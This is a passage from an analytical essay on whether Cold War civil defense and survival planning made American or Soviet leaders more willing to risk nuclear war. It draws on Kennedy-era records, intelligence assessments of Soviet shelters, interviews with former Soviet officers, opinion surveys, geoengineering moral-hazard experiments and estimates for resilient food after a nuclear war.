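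Kennedy tried again with a more specific case, asking Pittman to assume that 10 or 15 missiles might hit the United States and that the government would have five, six or seven days' notice of the invasion. He said an all-out nuclear exchange would be "a different problem". He asked what they should do with the people in the affected areas "in case some bombs go off". Part of his next sentence is inaudible, but he seems to have doubted that they could do anything effective.

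Noise then covers about 13 minutes of the tape. According to notes by John McCone, the CIA director, Kennedy asked about emergency steps during this time and was told that officials could make many arrangements without much publicity.

The White House did act on civil defense. The JFK Library's *National Security Action Memoranda* describes a file that begins on October 24 and contains a memorandum, "Acceleration of Civil Defense Activities". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, addressed it to the secretaries of state and defense and the director of emergency planning. But the government never evacuated the cities or invaded Cuba, and on October 28 Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

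### Three ways to read the exchange

Critics of civil defense could take "before we invade" to mean that Kennedy saw protection as a condition for attacking. He did put the evacuation before the invasion he was considering, which he thought might lead to nuclear strikes on American cities. If Pittman had told him there were trains and shelters for everyone, the invasion might have seemed more acceptable.

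The timing suggests that Kennedy wanted to protect the cities but did not make the invasion depend on it. He offered Pittman five to seven days, about as long as the troops needed to get ready, so an evacuation would not have delayed the invasion. The invasion preparations also continued after Pittman's answer, until Khrushchev gave way. A president who insisted on protecting the cities first would have had good reason to call them off on October 23.

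Kennedy's words fit better with a duty to protect people once an attack on them had become likely. He supposed that he had already decided to invade, and asked what the government should do for the people this would endanger. He had described civil defense to Congress as this kind of responsibility. But a sense of duty can also influence the decision itself, because a president who feels he must do something to protect his citizens before endangering them may find it easier to go ahead once he has done it.

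The lack of protection may also have been one restraint among many. Pittman gave Kennedy another reason to avoid an invasion, but Kennedy already had several. He expected the Soviet Union to respond to an attack on Cuba by seizing Berlin, and had told his advisers that this would leave him no alternative but to fire nuclear weapons, which he called "a hell of an alternative". On October 22 he told Eisenhower by telephone that an air strike might not destroy all the missiles. This mattered mainly because the surviving missiles could hit exposed American cities. But Kennedy had chosen the quarantine before Pittman spoke about shelters at the October 23 meeting.

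The exchange reads most naturally as Kennedy asking out of duty, though the weak protection available probably also made him somewhat more cautious. The idea that he would invade only if he could protect the cities has the least support. We can't tell from the transcript how he would have weighed an invasion if Pittman had given him a better answer. In it, he learns how little protection was available, but he makes no new decision about invading that would reveal a change of mind. The missing 13 minutes could contain such a decision, though nothing in McCone's summary suggests it.

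Kennedy asked about evacuation only for a small attack, not an all-out nuclear exchange. Eisenhower had likewise thought shelters worth discussing if the damage could be kept manageable. Both presidents saw a use for civil defense in the kind of war where it could most affect whether the country survived. That is also the kind of war that survival planning could most plausibly make more acceptable to a leader, because one who expects 10 or 15 missiles can imagine saving most of his people.

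### The presidents' own shelters

If private safety made a leader reckless, the effect might appear in records about his bunker. Eisenhower had one in the White House, left over from the Second World War. In January 1958 he told the National Security Council that it would be no good against a one-megaton bomb exploded in the Soviet embassy, less than a mile away. When an official remarked at the same meeting that the new addition to the State Department had no shelters, Dulles answered that the department was expendable. Strauss said that the Atomic Energy Commission had moved out of the city instead.

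The government planned for its own survival. Eisenhower mentioned exercises in which officials practiced dispersing, on the assumption that something would be left after an attack. In Kennedy's first year, his staff kept a file on the continuity of government that, according to the JFK Library, includes memoranda on relocation sites, transportation and fallout shelters for the executive branch. Together with the underground command posts that Lewis describes, these plans show that senior officials expected better protection than the public would get.

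None of these records links the arrangements to a greater willingness to take risks. This is fairly weak evidence that there was no such effect, because a president would be unlikely to record that having a bunker made him feel free to threaten war, and he might not even notice the effect himself. Still, Eisenhower had no faith in the shelter under his own house and said that talk of recuperation would be silly if everything else was destroyed, so he would have seen little to gain from surviving.

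### What weak protection cannot show

The United States never had the shelters the Gaither panel wanted. *Nuclear Fallout Shelters Were Never Going to Work* (Klara, 2017) reports that two-thirds of the country's fallout shelters were near likely targets. Some never received supplies, and in others the water drums leaked. Blast shelters would have cost as much as $200 billion by one estimate. The historian Alice George says in the JFK Library podcast that during the missile crisis the country had shelter space for just under a third of its people, and that most of it was unmarked and unstocked.

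One version of the charge is that weak shelters would give leaders false confidence, but neither president showed any sign of it in these conversations. Eisenhower questioned the hopeful numbers he heard, and Pittman told Kennedy plainly that an evacuation would take people to places with almost no protection from fallout. Klara adds that Kennedy was privately skeptical about public shelters.

The records are much weaker evidence of what good shelters would do. Presidents were cautious when protection was weak, which is consistent with both the critics' theory that protection makes leaders more willing to risk war and the advocates' denial of it. Critics could even claim some credit for the outcome, since they had helped to keep the shelters weak.

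The surviving documents are also incomplete. The council minutes are summaries by officials, who chose what to write down. Kaysen's paper still has deletions, and Kennedy ordered attendees of the July 1961 briefing not to reveal even its subject. The documents also cover only two presidents over about five years, so they may reflect what those two men were like. Nixon, who saw little difference between 30 million and 50 million dead, was president when the government decided to stop stocking shelters, around 1971.

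Only Hoegh explicitly told a president that protection would make the country more ready to use nuclear weapons, and he was predicting the effect of shelters that were never built. Eisenhower came closest to describing what strong protection would have meant to him when he said that shelters might help if air defenses first reduced the damage to a manageable level, but he did not say what he would then have been willing to risk.

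## Did large programs embolden the Soviet Union or other states?

The Soviet Union came much closer than the United States to building the protection that critics feared. Its program grew quickly from the late 1960s, and copying it in the mid-1970s would have cost Americans about $2 billion a year, more than twenty times what the United States was spending on its own program. Some American analysts thought the Soviet program would make Soviet leaders more willing to threaten or start a war. U.S. intelligence agencies spent about ten years assessing whether those analysts were right.

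### The alarm of the 1970s

Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union at the University of Miami, studied Soviet civil defense manuals and military writings and concluded that Moscow was seriously preparing to survive a nuclear war. He warned that a Soviet attack might kill as many as 100 million Americans, while the Soviet Union might lose fewer people than it had in the Second World War. The Pentagon's civil defense agency paid for some of his research, including *Shelters in Soviet War Survival Strategy* (Gouré 1978).

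Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, made this case to a wider public in a July 1977 article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". He argued that Soviet strategists did not regard nuclear war as mutual suicide and expected the better prepared country to win and "emerge a viable society". That October he told a dinner at Harvard that the Soviet Union would surpass the United States in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982, according to The Harvard Crimson (1977). Pipes had also led a secret panel of outside experts on Soviet strategy. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union had a strategy for fighting a nuclear war and was building the forces to carry it out, according to an interview recorded by the Boston broadcaster WGBH.

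In a 1977 study for Boeing, which OTA summarized, T. K. Jones estimated that an American attack would kill 27 percent of the Soviet population if people walked away from the cities for a day without digging shelters, and 4 percent if they dug them. If the government carried out its full evacuation plan and people built hasty shelters, he estimated that 2 percent would die, or roughly 5 million people.

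These writers mostly feared coercion. Harvard International Review's *Implications of Soviet Strategy* argues that a country able to win a nuclear exchange can gain the advantage in any lesser conflict by escalating, because its opponent will be unable or unwilling to follow. By this reasoning, shelters might help the Soviet Union get its way in Berlin or the Middle East without firing a missile.

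The evidence showed more about what Soviet officers would try to do in a war than about whether Soviet leaders would risk one. Friel (2012), summarizing Gouré and Pipes, notes that a country with a war-winning doctrine is not necessarily planning an attack. Soviet leaders might only have wanted to survive and recover if a general war broke out. Jones estimated what a dispersed population might escape, but he could not know whether anyone in the Kremlin believed similar figures.

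### A divided government

CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (November 1976) was the intelligence agencies' first detailed review of the subject in six years. The agencies found a larger and better developed program than they had expected, with at least 50,000 full-time staff and hardened bunkers for the leadership, but they saw no sign of a crash effort or a target date. They thought that with enough warning, evacuation could limit immediate casualties to a few percent of the urban population, but they were unsure how many evacuees fallout would later reach.

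The agencies disagreed about whether any of this would change Soviet behavior. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered the program a prudent hedge against attack and thought it would "not materially increase Soviet willingness to risk a nuclear exchange". The intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force accepted the facts in the memorandum but thought its conclusions too mild. They predicted that Soviet leaders would increasingly use their ability to survive a war as a means of manipulating decisions in NATO and the Third World.

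A month later, officials from several departments finished a review of American civil defense policy, summarized in the State Department's *Executive Summary of a Report*. They could not agree on the strategic implications either, and wrote that nobody could confidently estimate whether civil defense would make Moscow readier to coerce the United States. They expected an all-out surprise exchange to cause about 130 million American casualties and 80 million Soviet ones. The Soviet Union could greatly widen that gap by evacuating its cities first, but the officials described an obstacle that Gouré's warning about unequal losses had left out. The evacuation would put every American nuclear force on full alert, if a crisis had not already done so, and within a few days the United States would have many more weapons ready to use. Once the evacuees went home, they would be as exposed as before.

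Evacuation is a poor tool for blackmail. Standing shelters could have supported a threat for years, but they covered only a small part of the urban population. To get most of the protection in the alarming forecasts, Soviet leaders would have had to evacuate their cities in the middle of a crisis, which would have been visible and very expensive. OTA listed reasons they might hold back, including the economic disruption and the chance of provoking an American attack. They never evacuated their cities during a Cold War crisis.

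The officials also pointed out that American war plans targeted the political, economic and military resources that would let the Soviet Union recover as a major power, not the Soviet population as such. By that standard, saving Soviet citizens did little to weaken the American deterrent, though protecting factories and officials could.

For the United States, the officials set out three levels of national survival. About 80 million Americans, a third of the population, would probably survive a large attack with almost no federal program. A moderate program could raise that to about half the population. Reaching three-quarters would cost about $215 million a year if the country relied on evacuation and had a week's notice, and $1.8 billion or more if it wanted blast shelters ready at all times. The officials thought that a modest program would hardly change how Moscow saw the strategic balance,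 but that blast shelters could look to Soviet leaders like part of a preparation to strike first, much as Soviet shelters had looked to Gouré.

### The 1977 assessment

The agencies tried again in 1977 and produced a report of about 350 pages. Samuel Huntington summarized it for Brzezinski in the National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977). The analysts assumed that the United States fired 2,200 weapons at economic targets, and estimated Soviet losses according to how long the country had to prepare:

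| Time to prepare | Deaths | Total casualties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
| More than 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

One day of warning would save comparatively few people, because the country needed two or three days to evacuate most of its urban population. The analysts expected city shelters to hold only 15 to 30 percent of that population even by 1985.

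The outlook for the economy was much worse. The analysts found that the Soviet Union could not prevent massive industrial damage, economic breakdown and the destruction of its most significant material achievements, so even after a perfect evacuation the survivors would return to a ruined country.

The analysts judged that Soviet leaders had a favorable view of their civil defense and almost certainly believed it would improve the country's chance of survival. But nuclear war was so uncertain that the leaders could not be confident how much protection they would get. The analysts therefore concluded that the current civil defenses "will not embolden them" to deliberately expose the country to a higher risk of nuclear attack, and saw no reason to expect this to change in the foreseeable future.

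This is the most direct official answer to the charge, but its reasoning has a gap. A leader who is unsure whether a plan will save 20 million or 60 million people still expects it to save some, so he may accept slightly more risk. Uncertainty removes this effect only if he plans for the worst case. The finding about industry supports the judgment better. If Soviet leaders cared about their factories, armies and standing as a superpower as well as the number of survivors, evacuation would not have prevented most of their potential losses. The summary cites no statement by a Soviet leader, so the judgment also rested on American analysts' assumptions about what Soviet leaders believed.

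Huntington expected the report to leak and thought that "both the alarmists and the relaxers" would find support in it. CIA officials had the same worry when they considered publishing a version. In the January 1978 memo *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense*, they feared that newspapers would report the $2 billion cost and the 20 million casualties but ignore the caveats. The agency published its study that July anyway.

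In December 1978 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which advised the president on arms negotiations, gave a more pessimistic forecast of how well the Soviet program would work. According to OTA, ACDA's study found that blast shelters might cut deaths by only a fifth, and that the United States could cancel out this reduction by aiming more weapons at cities. Evacuation might reduce deaths to between 25 and 35 million, but some 50 million might die if the United States attacked the evacuees. If it used its reserve weapons and exploded them at ground level to spread fallout, between 70 and 85 million might die. ACDA also assumed that one-third to two-thirds of evacuees would have little protection from fallout, while others thought almost everyone could dig an adequate shelter in a week or two.

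For the highest of these figures, ACDA estimated what American forces could do if they hunted down refugees, which American war plans did not call for. A Soviet leader deciding how much to trust an evacuation still had to consider that possibility, and he could not rule it out.

In CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986), the agencies used a newer model and estimated at least 162 million immediate casualties with little or no civil defense, and at least 30 million with full sheltering and evacuation. Both figures assume that the Soviet Union prepared in time and struck first. Most of the agencies now thought that Soviet leaders considered their program credible and an advantage over the United States, but the State Department's bureau saw no indication that the leaders expected more than a marginal contribution from it. All of the agencies expected casualties to be higher in 1992 than in 1984,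 because American weapons were improving faster than Soviet shelters. They had also found no new civil defense initiative in response to worsening relations after 1980, although they admitted that their information was limited. A government counting on its shelters in a confrontation would probably have hurried to improve them.

### What Soviet officers later said

Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* reports that Brezhnev said in public several times that a nuclear war would be "unwinnable" and "madness". The American alarmists discounted such statements as propaganda. After the Cold War, researchers could ask people who had seen him in private.

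*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, draws on interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons specialists. General Andrian Danilevich, who had helped write the General Staff's main reference work on strategy, described a 1972 exercise in which officers showed the leadership what an American first strike would do. It would kill 80 million citizens, destroy 85 percent of industry and leave the armed forces with a thousandth of their strength. He said Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were visibly terrified. When Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads, his hand trembled, and he asked the defense minister several times whether it was really only an exercise.

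Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, conclude from the interviews that no one in the Soviet leadership believed survival was possible, although it was a firm tenet of Soviet ideology. They regard this as evidence against Pipes. Their conclusion fits what Danilevich said about Brezhnev, but Danilevich also said that General Staff officers accepted the possibility of survival until the early 1980s, and thought they could win by striking the United States and then using their general superiority.

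Danilevich also said that the General Staff buried the 1972 forecast because it was so bad for morale. In later studies, analysts adjusted their models so that more warheads missed or failed to explode, and fewer burst on the ground and spread fallout. He said the adjustments made nuclear war look "more palatable" and somewhat more possible, and that this attitude lasted until the early or middle 1980s.

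That comes close to the critics' theory that a hopeful forecast can make war more acceptable. But the analysts produced this forecast by assuming that American weapons would work badly, not that Soviet shelters would work well. Danilevich also did not name any decision that the softer forecasts changed, and he said no crisis of the 1970s was serious enough for the General Staff even to consider using nuclear weapons.

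Danilevich gave a better example of a forecast changing a leader's mind, though in the opposite direction. In the early 1980s Fidel Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line against the United States, including possible nuclear strikes. The General Staff explained to him what a Soviet strike on the United States would do to Cuba's environment, and Danilevich said this changed Castro's position considerably. If the story is accurate, Castro became more cautious when he learned that his own country would suffer. That supports the charge's assumption that leaders respond to the losses they expect at home, but it does not show that a shelter program would have reassured Castro.

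The officers were speaking from memory and had reasons to present themselves as sober men who had never wanted a war. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with its findings. But Danilevich admitted to the doctored models and the belief in victory, which makes it harder to dismiss his account as an attempt to improve his reputation.

### Geist's history

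Edward Geist, a historian who has worked in both countries' archives, gives the fullest account of the Soviet program. In his research on the years from 1953 to 1962, summarized in Sovietologist's *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense* (2012), he found that the government built a significant number of shelters at considerable cost, but that they were far too few, and too weak, to protect the population from an all-out American attack.

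Khrushchev threatened Western rights in Berlin and put missiles in Cuba during those years. Danilevich thought the Soviet Union would have been most likely to use nuclear weapons under Khrushchev, and that fear had set in under Brezhnev. Yet protection was weaker under Khrushchev and the program expanded under Brezhnev, which is the opposite of what we would expect if large programs emboldened leaders. However, the two men also differed in temperament, and the American arsenal had changed.

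*Armageddon Insurance* (Geist, 2019) follows the American and Soviet civil defense programs to the end of the Cold War. It finds that officials on each side regarded their own program as a failure, and that there is little historical evidence for the strategic arguments against civil defense. Soviet leaders did not see their program as an advantage they could use, and they became more skeptical of it from the mid-1970s on. The 1986 Chernobyl accident increased their doubts. The American agencies were therefore roughly right in 1977 that the program would not embolden Soviet leaders, but they probably overestimated how highly those leaders thought of it.

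Geist also suggests why a government would pay for shelters it did not trust. In the talk *Armageddon Insurance* (CISAC, 2014), he argued that American and Soviet civil defense policies came out of struggles between domestic institutions and sometimes contradicted declared strategy. In *Conclusion* (2019), he adds that Soviet ideology drove the program while making it less plausible. If so, Gouré and Pipes could not safely infer the Kremlin's intentions from the number of its shelters.

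### Switzerland, Sweden, Finland and China

Defenders of civil defense often point to the countries with the best shelters. Switzerland has roughly one shelter place for every resident. Sweden has places for about 7 million of its 10.5 million people, and Finland for nearly 5 million of its 5.6 million. All three had cautious foreign policies throughout the Cold War, and Sweden and Switzerland both gave up plans to acquire nuclear weapons.

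These cases show that a country can protect most of its people without becoming aggressive, but they are much weaker evidence that protection has no effect on risk-taking, because none of the three had much to gain from a confrontation. Switzerland, for example, was neutral and had no distant allies to defend and no rival to force out of a disputed city. In the earlier model, its value of winning was close to zero, so even a large fall in expected losses would have given its leaders no reason to take a risk. A fair test would compare two nuclear superpowers, only one of which had shelters on the Swiss scale.

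In March 1969 Chinese troops clashed with Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island, in the Ussuri River, and later that year Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear strike. Mao Zedong had millions of people dig tunnels under Chinese cities, but most of the digging followed the clash, so the tunnels cannot explain it. China also became more cautious during the digging, reopening talks with Moscow that autumn and then seeking better relations with the United States.

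Mao was tolerant of nuclear war before China built its tunnels. In 1957 he told communist leaders in Moscow that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and imperialism would be destroyed. A historian who knew only that China had a ruthless leader and many tunnels might mistakenly conclude that the tunnels had made him ruthless.

All four countries built shelters because they feared attack. Threatened states build more shelters and also get into more crises, so protection can look dangerous even if it is harmless. Including neutral states with good shelters in the comparison makes protection look safer.

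### Europe's return to preparedness

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived civil defense across Europe. In January 2025 the Norwegian government proposed restoring a requirement, dropped in 1998, for shelters in large new buildings. In March the European Commission urged households to keep enough supplies to manage alone for 72 hours. In June the head of Germany's civil protection agency said he wanted to quickly find shelter for a million people in tunnels, underground stations and basements. Germany had about 580 usable public shelters left from the Cold War, with room for roughly half a percent of its population.

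Much of the criticism was about alarmism. Many people mocked a video in which a European commissioner cheerfully unpacked her emergency bag. The old charge that planning makes war more acceptable has survived mainly in the peace movement. German doctors who oppose nuclear weapons have objected to preparing hospitals for mass casualties, arguing that it accustoms people to the idea of war. Their claim is about the public rather than leaders, and it closely resembles what E. P. Thompson wrote in 1980. Russian officials describe European rearmament in general as preparation for war with Russia.

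The claim about leaders is harder to apply here. Three days of water and tinned food help in a power cut or after sabotage, but they would hardly change a prime minister's estimate of the losses in a nuclear war. Most of these governments also have no nuclear weapons to threaten with. They decide how much military help to give Ukraine and how firmly to answer Russian sabotage, and a government that can keep the power on may feel freer to give more help and respond more firmly. But the governments that feel most threatened by Russia tend both to prepare more and to support Ukraine more, so a correlation between the two would not show that stockpiles make leaders bolder.

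## What do surveys and experiments show about protection and risk-taking?

People who want shelters differ from people who don't, so surveys of individuals share a weakness with comparisons of governments. But pollsters can at least ask both groups about war, and experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing who gets protection. Both methods reveal more about the public than about leaders.

### Did Americans think shelters made war likelier?

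*The Fallout Protection Booklet* (Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues, 1963) reports a telephone survey of 3,514 people in eight American cities, conducted in the third week of December 1961, while newspapers were still covering the dispute over shelters. When asked whether "If we build shelters for everyone, war will be more likely to happen," 16 percent agreed, 75 percent disagreed and 9 percent did not know. Only a small minority of respondents therefore shared the view of the professors who had written to Kennedy the month before.

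The Office of Civil Defense paid for the survey, and the interviewers picked names from telephone directories. The researchers warned that the results could not be rigorously projected to the whole country, although the answers varied little from city to city and resembled those in national polls. The question also did not specify why war would become more likely, so someone who agreed might have expected Khrushchev to feel threatened or Kennedy to feel safe.

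Even a unanimous answer would be very weak evidence about leaders. The respondents were guessing how two men they had never met would behave in a crisis, and most had no special knowledge. Their opinions could make it easier or harder for a president to build shelters, but they don't show what he would do once he had them.

Surveys are more useful for testing whether shelters made the public complacent. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) describes 1,828 interviews in nine northeastern communities between late January and early March 1963. Levine and Modell also published an article, *American Public Opinion and the Fallout-Shelter Issue*, in 1965. About nine in ten people had an opinion on shelters, and six in ten of those were in favor. But only three people in the main sample mentioned shelters or civil defense when asked about problems facing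 their town or the country.

People who worried more about nuclear war were more likely to favor shelters, and support grew during the interview after people answered questions about war. These findings fit poorly with the idea that shelters had lulled the public into accepting danger. The people who knew most about nuclear matters were less likely to favor shelters.

The survey did find false confidence, but it rested mainly on the country's weapons rather than on shelters. Some 71 percent thought the United States could successfully defend itself against a nuclear missile attack, which it could not. When interviewers asked how, most people expressed faith in deterrence or mentioned existing defense systems. People also believed that shelters would help. Asked about people in their neighborhood, 71 percent thought they would have at least an even chance of surviving an attack if they were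 in fallout shelters, compared with 35 percent who thought so without shelters.

Shelter publicity may even have made Americans more skeptical of their government's nuclear tests. Heibel (2023), in *Unintended Protection Factor*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, argues that government leaflets, seminars and shelter design competitions taught people what fallout does, and that they then applied this knowledge to the tests. Heibel's evidence includes government records and Chicago-area newspapers, but it is difficult to separate the effect of the leaflets from that of the tests, which were alarming in themselves. Still, survival planning could plausibly increase public pressure for prevention in this way.

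Later polling asked different questions. Jiri Nehnevajsa, a sociologist at the University of Pittsburgh, analyzed hour-long interviews with 1,620 adults across the country in the last weeks of 1978, a few months after Carter signed his civil defense directive. In *Some Ecological Contexts of Attitudes Concerning Issues of Civil Defense*, Nehnevajsa (1983) gives the main question as "How likely do you think it is that we're in for another World War", one in which countries would use nuclear weapons. People chose from five answers ranging from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and 2.3 percent volunteered that it would never happen.

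Nehnevajsa grouped the survey's other questions under the danger to particular places, the chances of survival, the cost of civil defense, and whether people would want or obey an evacuation. None of these topics covered whether civil defense makes war more likely. He did find that people in poorer counties gave higher estimates of both the chance of war and the chance of surviving it in a shelter. Even if the two beliefs are linked, people can expect a war without being willing to risk one. And since Nehnevajsa compared counties, the people who expected war may not have been the same people who expected to survive.

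A broader review, Fiske's *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, suggests why neither comfort nor alarm was very strong. Fiske found that the typical adult believed nuclear war would be horrific but felt and did little about it. If people rarely think about a danger, a new evacuation plan is unlikely to change how much of it they will tolerate.

### Were shelter owners readier for war?

If protection makes people more warlike, the effect might appear in those who already have it. Science News expressed this suspicion in the headline *Shelter Owners Pro-War* (1963), but two surveys from the same period only partly support it.

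The telephone interviewers had asked people to suppose they had become convinced that Russia would start a war. Should the United States strike first? Overall, 49 percent were in favor and 37 percent opposed. In a second report on the same interviews, Berlo (1963) compared four groups according to their interest in having a shelter:

| Interest in a home shelter | Favor striking first | Oppose striking first | Think they could protect themselves from fallout if bombs hit their community |
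| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has one | 41% | 55% | 69% |
| Plans to build one | 46% | 43% | 57% |
| Has only considered it | 52% | 35% | 40% |
| Has not thought about it | 50% | 36% | 26% |

The people who were most confident about protecting themselves were the least willing to strike first, the opposite of what we would expect if protection encouraged risk-taking. But only 1.4 percent of the sample, or about 50 people, had a shelter. With so few, the gap between 41 and 50 percent could easily be chance, though the gap between 55 and 36 percent is harder to dismiss. About half of the shelter owners also had at least fifteen years of schooling, compared with a quarter of those who had never thought about a shelter, so their education may explain their caution better than their shelters do.

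The question also covers only a war that the other side is already going to start, in which striking first might look like self-defense. A person could oppose striking first and still want the president to take a hard line over Berlin.

Levine and Modell obtained interviews in 76 homes whose owners said they had a shelter. The shelter builders tended to regard armed force as a legitimate tool of national policy, while their neighbors tended to think it inherently evil. The builders did not favor a preemptive attack, but they did not want the country to promise never to make one. They were less keen than other people on moving money from weapons to medical research. But they supported limits on the use of force as strongly as anyone if a strong world organization could guarantee them.

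These opinions seem more likely to have led people to build shelters than to have resulted from the shelters. Someone who thinks force is a normal part of international life will expect it to be used and may want to prepare. The builders also had little reason to feel invulnerable. Only half of the shelters met the government's structural standards, just 13 had ventilators, and few owners expressed great confidence that their shelter would save them.

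*Divergent Reactions to the Threat of War* (Ekman et al., 1963) compared shelter groups with peace groups. The comparison helps explain why people respond so differently to the same threat, but it is a poor test of the effects of shelters, because both groups had chosen their response and almost anyone would seem warlike compared with peace activists.

The telephone survey was part of an experiment. In May 1962 the researchers mailed a government booklet on fallout protection to a randomly chosen half of the people they had interviewed, and later that month they tried to interview everyone again. The random choice matters because, as Berlo observed, people tend to seek out civil defense messages that support what they already think. If the half who were mailed the booklet had become more willing to strike first than the other half, the booklet would have been the likely cause. But the figures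 in the table come from the interviews before the mailing, so they lack the benefit of random assignment.

To test directly whether survival planning makes catastrophe more acceptable, researchers could tell a random half of their subjects that their country had good shelters or a missile shield, and then ask everyone how hard the country should press an opponent. Researchers have done more to test a related fear in climate policy.

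### What happened in the climate games?

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to limit global warming, for example by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Critics worry that it could create a moral hazard, because people who expect this backup to protect them may stop trying to prevent warming by cutting emissions.

Andrews, Delton and Kline tested this worry in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). They put people into groups that had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One member of each group, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the "citizens", decided how much to contribute to gradual efforts to cut emissions. The researchers could see whether citizens contributed less once they had a backup, and whether policymakers expected them to.

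In the game, the citizens went on contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected contributions to stop, so they did not use geoengineering, although everyone would have been better off if they had. The loss came from this mistaken expectation of moral hazard, which Kline (2022), in *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering*, calls "moral hazard anticipation".

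A sensible policymaker could make this mistake in the following hypothetical case. Suppose a group needs 100 units of effort to avoid disaster. Citizens contribute 70, and geoengineering would add 40. If the policymaker expects geoengineering to reduce contributions to 50, he predicts a total of only 90. He rejects it as a waste of money because he thinks the disaster would happen anyway. The group is left with 70 and suffers the disaster. If he had used geoengineering and citizens had kept contributing 70, the total would have been 110, enough to avoid the disaster.

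Officials who decide on civil defense can be in a similar position. In 1958, Eisenhower's council warned against public overconfidence in shelter, anticipating moral hazard among citizens. It had many other reasons to reject a national shelter program, but if a government withheld a good program only because it expected moral hazard, and was wrong, people could die as a result. The game is therefore a reason for critics of survival planning to check their assumptions about the public.

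The game is much weaker evidence for the main charge, that survival planning makes leaders themselves more willing to risk catastrophe. In the game, the policymaker controlled the backup and the citizens did the prevention. In a nuclear crisis, a president does both, since he can order an evacuation and decide whether to make a concession. To test the charge, the game would have needed a policymaker who had a shelter and chose how much risk to run.

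The game also made the backup and prevention work together. Andrews and colleagues describe geoengineering as able to succeed only alongside other measures. In the invented example, the citizens' 70 units avert the disaster with geoengineering but achieve nothing without it, so the backup gives citizens a better reason to contribute. A fallout shelter, by contrast, makes failed diplomacy less harmful without making diplomacy more likely to succeed, which in the earlier model weakens the reason to make a concession.

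Other experiments on geoengineering have had similar results. Cherry and colleagues, in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had groups of players with different interests decide how much to spend on cutting emissions and whether to reflect sunlight. They found no moral hazard, and average spending on emission cuts rose when geoengineering was available. Perhaps some players disliked geoengineering enough to spend more on avoiding it. A frightening evacuation plan might similarly make voters more willing to support prevention.

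*Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (2022) reports a field experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people. Information about geoengineering mostly did not change their willingness to support a large American environmental group. The sample was very large, and the experiment measured actual behavior rather than stated intentions. But reading a message on Facebook is a weak form of reassurance, and supporting an environmental group is only loosely connected to cutting emissions.

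Kline says that most existing studies find no decline in prevention when geoengineering is available. This is fairly good evidence against assuming that any backup will make the public give up on prevention. But unlike a leader in a confrontation, the people in these studies had no rival to intimidate and nothing to win by accepting more danger.

### How much of the benefit might risk-taking cancel?

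Survival planning is often compared to seat belts. Some evidence suggests that people drive a little less safely when they wear one, but they are still safer overall. The value of either protection depends on how much of its benefit is canceled by riskier behavior. In the worked example of a leader who runs the greatest risk he can justify, riskier behavior cancels about nine-tenths of what shelters would otherwise save at home.

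The only numerical estimate for a real catastrophe plan is far lower. It comes from David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun for years. The world stores about half a year of food. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the people who survived the explosions would die if the sun disappeared for five years. The paper argues for preparing to produce foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

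Denkenberger and colleagues recognized that such a plan could create a moral hazard, because governments might keep more weapons if they thought people would still have food after a nuclear war. To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers looked at what happened in the reverse case, when governments learned about nuclear winter in the 1980s and had reason to expect a nuclear war to be worse.

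The researchers concluded that moral hazard would cancel about 1 percent of the benefit of the food plan. They based this on how nuclear arsenals changed after the discovery of nuclear winter, which raised the number of deaths people expected from a nuclear war from hundreds of millions to billions. They rounded this roughly tenfold rise to an increase of 1,000 percent. Arsenals then shrank by about 20 percent before the Cold War ended. The researchers reasoned that this would reduce the potential damage by only about 10 percent, because the first weapons removed would have been aimed at less populated places with less to burn. Dividing 10 percent by 1,000 percent gave them an elasticity of 0.01, the percentage change in damage for each 1 percent change in the harm people expect.

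The paper uses wider ranges in its two cost-effectiveness models. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one, partly from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes, and Anders Sandberg chose those for the other. The table shows how much of the plan's benefit each model assumes that moral hazard would cancel, with 90 percent of the probability inside each range:

| Catastrophe | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
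| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 1–10% (mean 4%) | 0.1–1% (mean 0.4%) |
| Loss of a tenth of world food production | 0.5–5% (mean 2%) | 0.01–0.1% (mean 0.04%) |

For nuclear war, the two ranges overlap only at 1 percent. The survey model's range extends higher to allow for calculation errors, and Sandberg's extends lower because the Soviet Union was going bankrupt and might have cut its weapons anyway. The numbers are lower for smaller food shortages because many of those would come from bad weather or volcanoes, which don't depend on a government's willingness to take risks.

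The historical step is the weakest, though it has some support from Mikhail Gorbachev, who gave the nuclear winter studies as one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal. Like Danilevich's story about Castro, this suggests that leaders can become more cautious when they learn that a war would do more harm than they had thought. But Gorbachev had other reasons, and nobody knows how much of the 20 percent to attribute to this one.

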